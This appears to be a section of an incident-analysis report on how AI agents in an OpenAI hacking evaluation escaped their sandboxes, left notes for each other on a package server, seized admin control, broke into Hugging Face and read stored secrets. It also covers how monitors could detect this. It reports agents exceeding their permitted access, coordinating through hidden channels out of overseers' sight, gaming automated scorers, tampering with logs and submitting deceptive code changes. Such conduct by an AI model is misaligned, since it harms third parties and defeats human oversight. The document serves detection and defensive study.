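Hugging Face's responders noticed several behaviors that looked more like the work of an automated loop than of a careful human intruder. Elastic lists them in its guide to the incident, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists similar ones, along with actions carried out in parallel. The scores described earlier could catch some of these behaviors if the log contains the fields needed to compute them.

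| Sign | Score that might catch it | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an action that has already succeeded | timing or combination | the result of each call |
| Follows a skilful step with a malformed command | combination | error messages |
| Searches for the names of test tasks | actor | the text of searches |
| Takes a detour that no person would choose | combination, at best | the task |
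| Produces long stretches of incoherent or invented text | none of the three | the full text |
| Leaves encryption keys behind | none of the three | file contents |

Repeated commands are the easiest to score. Elastic suggests that they come from parallel copies of the agent or from an agent that has lost track of its earlier work. If an identical command follows a successful one in only 1 of 200 cases on some machine, a repeat there scores 7.6 bits, and a gap of two seconds between the commands would add to the score.

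These signs distinguish agents from people, though, and are little help in telling whether an agent is doing harm. Every session in a company's own agent log comes from an agent, and a harmless agent may well repeat a successful search or mistype a command. Elastic recommends using the signs as context for other alerts, not as standalone rules. The signs are most useful when the log names a person. If A. Rao's account starts repeating successful commands seconds apart, an agent is probably using it, whether or not Rao knows.

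An actor score looks more promising for finding the harm itself at Hugging Face. A machine that converts datasets all day has a narrow, regular history, much like the HDFS file system, so its first shell command would score high. Elastic's outcome rules cover the same step without a baseline.

The timing of requests could also have helped reveal the compromise. OpenAI reports that a script on the compromised machines fetched new instructions every five seconds. If requests arrived at random with an average gap of five seconds, only about 1.5% of gaps would last between 4.9 and 5.1 seconds, so ten such gaps in a row practically rule out random traffic. Plenty of harmless software also checks for updates on a fixed schedule, so the pattern is suspicious only on a machine that didn't show it before.

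### Two months of signals at OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of the underlying behaviour long before July. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the board and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

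On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan for open connections on the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as both a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

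In this case the detector worked and the investigators found the right cause two weeks before the first theft from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the advice. One plausible reason is that an agent in a hacking test is expected to scan networks, so the activity looked normal for the agent's stated task, even though that task didn't extend to OpenAI's own servers.

On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the server, another alert led responders to an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not yet aware of the message board or its significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet again. Later that day the agents had a new board, where they wrote messages as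 folder names. A log that records only tool names and times would show agents creating folders, which would not look suspicious.

OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion through an alert about separate attacks. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July after reading the company's disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual calls by accounts associated with the package server. The calls came from new attacks on OpenAI's own systems, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert, and agents read 956 stored secrets in the meantime.

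While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own intrusion, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The search took so long because Hugging Face had logged an intrusion without knowing who was responsible, while OpenAI had logged odd behaviour without knowing of a victim, and the connection became clear only when people compared the two logs.

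Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. When OpenAI replayed the incident, its expanded monitor raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but staff had received a real alert two weeks before the breach. An extra alert helps only if it leads someone to stop the run, so OpenAI's newer rule that staff must pause an activity they can't quickly clear may matter as much as the monitor.

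### What outside investigators found

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review of the agents' behaviour by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI-safety group. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it.

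Comparing each agent with its peers would have helped little, because so many agents were on the board that the odd behaviour had become normal for the group. A monitor that scores each session separately can also miss the coordination, since any one agent may only read a note and try the idea in it. A search for groups of mildly odd records, like the one Das and colleagues proposed, suits this case better.

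The agents also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI reports that they were mostly trying to fool automated scorers, with little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. It also reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors and scoring programs received, but this doesn't rule out a successful attempt that left no trace.

The most useful finding for risk ranking, from OpenAI's own analysis, is that the tasks agents discussed on the board were mostly ones no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks were 198 of ExploitGym's 898, or 22%, but made up 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Session length, which has so far mainly caused false alarms, and task difficulty both seem to be real risk factors here, but they are hard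 to separate because agents work longest on tasks they can't solve. A team could put long sessions on apparently impossible tasks near the front of its queue without any model of normal behaviour. The 47-fold difference comes from a single hacking test, so the effect may be much smaller in office work.

Three people carried out the outside review over six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific (2026), which reposted the review's opening under the same title. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the notes in May, the alert in June and the attack on 19 July. We therefore rely on OpenAI's account of why the early signals led to so little action.

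The investigators also needed language models to read so many sessions, and they mostly used GPT-5.6, which had played a small part in the incident. They report that in one case GPT-5.6 failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. They found no evidence that the omission was deliberate, but a reviewer who reads only a model's summary could rank such a session far too low.

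### Where the time went

The table separates five episodes. "Recognition" means that people responsible for responding understood roughly what was happening.

| What the agents did | Began | First signal | Recognition | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left notes for one another at OpenAI | 12 May | about 26 May, seen by an internal team | after 6 July | by 26 August |
| Took control of the package server | 26 June | 27 June, automatic alert | 5 July, after a crash | by 26 August |
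| Broke into Hugging Face, as seen there | 11 July | by 13 July | probably 13 July | 16 July |
| Broke into Hugging Face, as seen at OpenAI | 11 July | 19 July, alert about other activity | 20 July | 21 July |
| Attacked OpenAI's own systems again | 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, by 17:37 | by 26 August |

The delays in the table have different causes. When agents took over the package server, the alert came within a day, but responders didn't understand how far the agents had got until eight days later, after a crash. A better ranking would have saved at most that first day. On OpenAI's side of the Hugging Face break-in, no signal reached the responders for eight days, but they made the connection within a day of receiving one. Better detection could have saved a week there.

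These delays come only from incidents that people discovered, and in two of the five rows the agents drew attention by crashing a server or breaking into a company with its own security team. Agents that quietly copied a few files might never have appeared in the table. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These cases show that the July intrusion was not an isolated event, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many others went unnoticed.

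OpenAI also doesn't report how many other alerts its tools raised during those weeks, and Hugging Face's disclosure mentions only "daily noise". Without that number, the decision of 27 June to let the run continue is hard to judge. It was a serious lapse if the network scan was one of three alerts that day, but if it was one of 3,000, most of them set off by harmless experiments, the staff on call faced the same base-rate problem as Axelsson's lone security officer.
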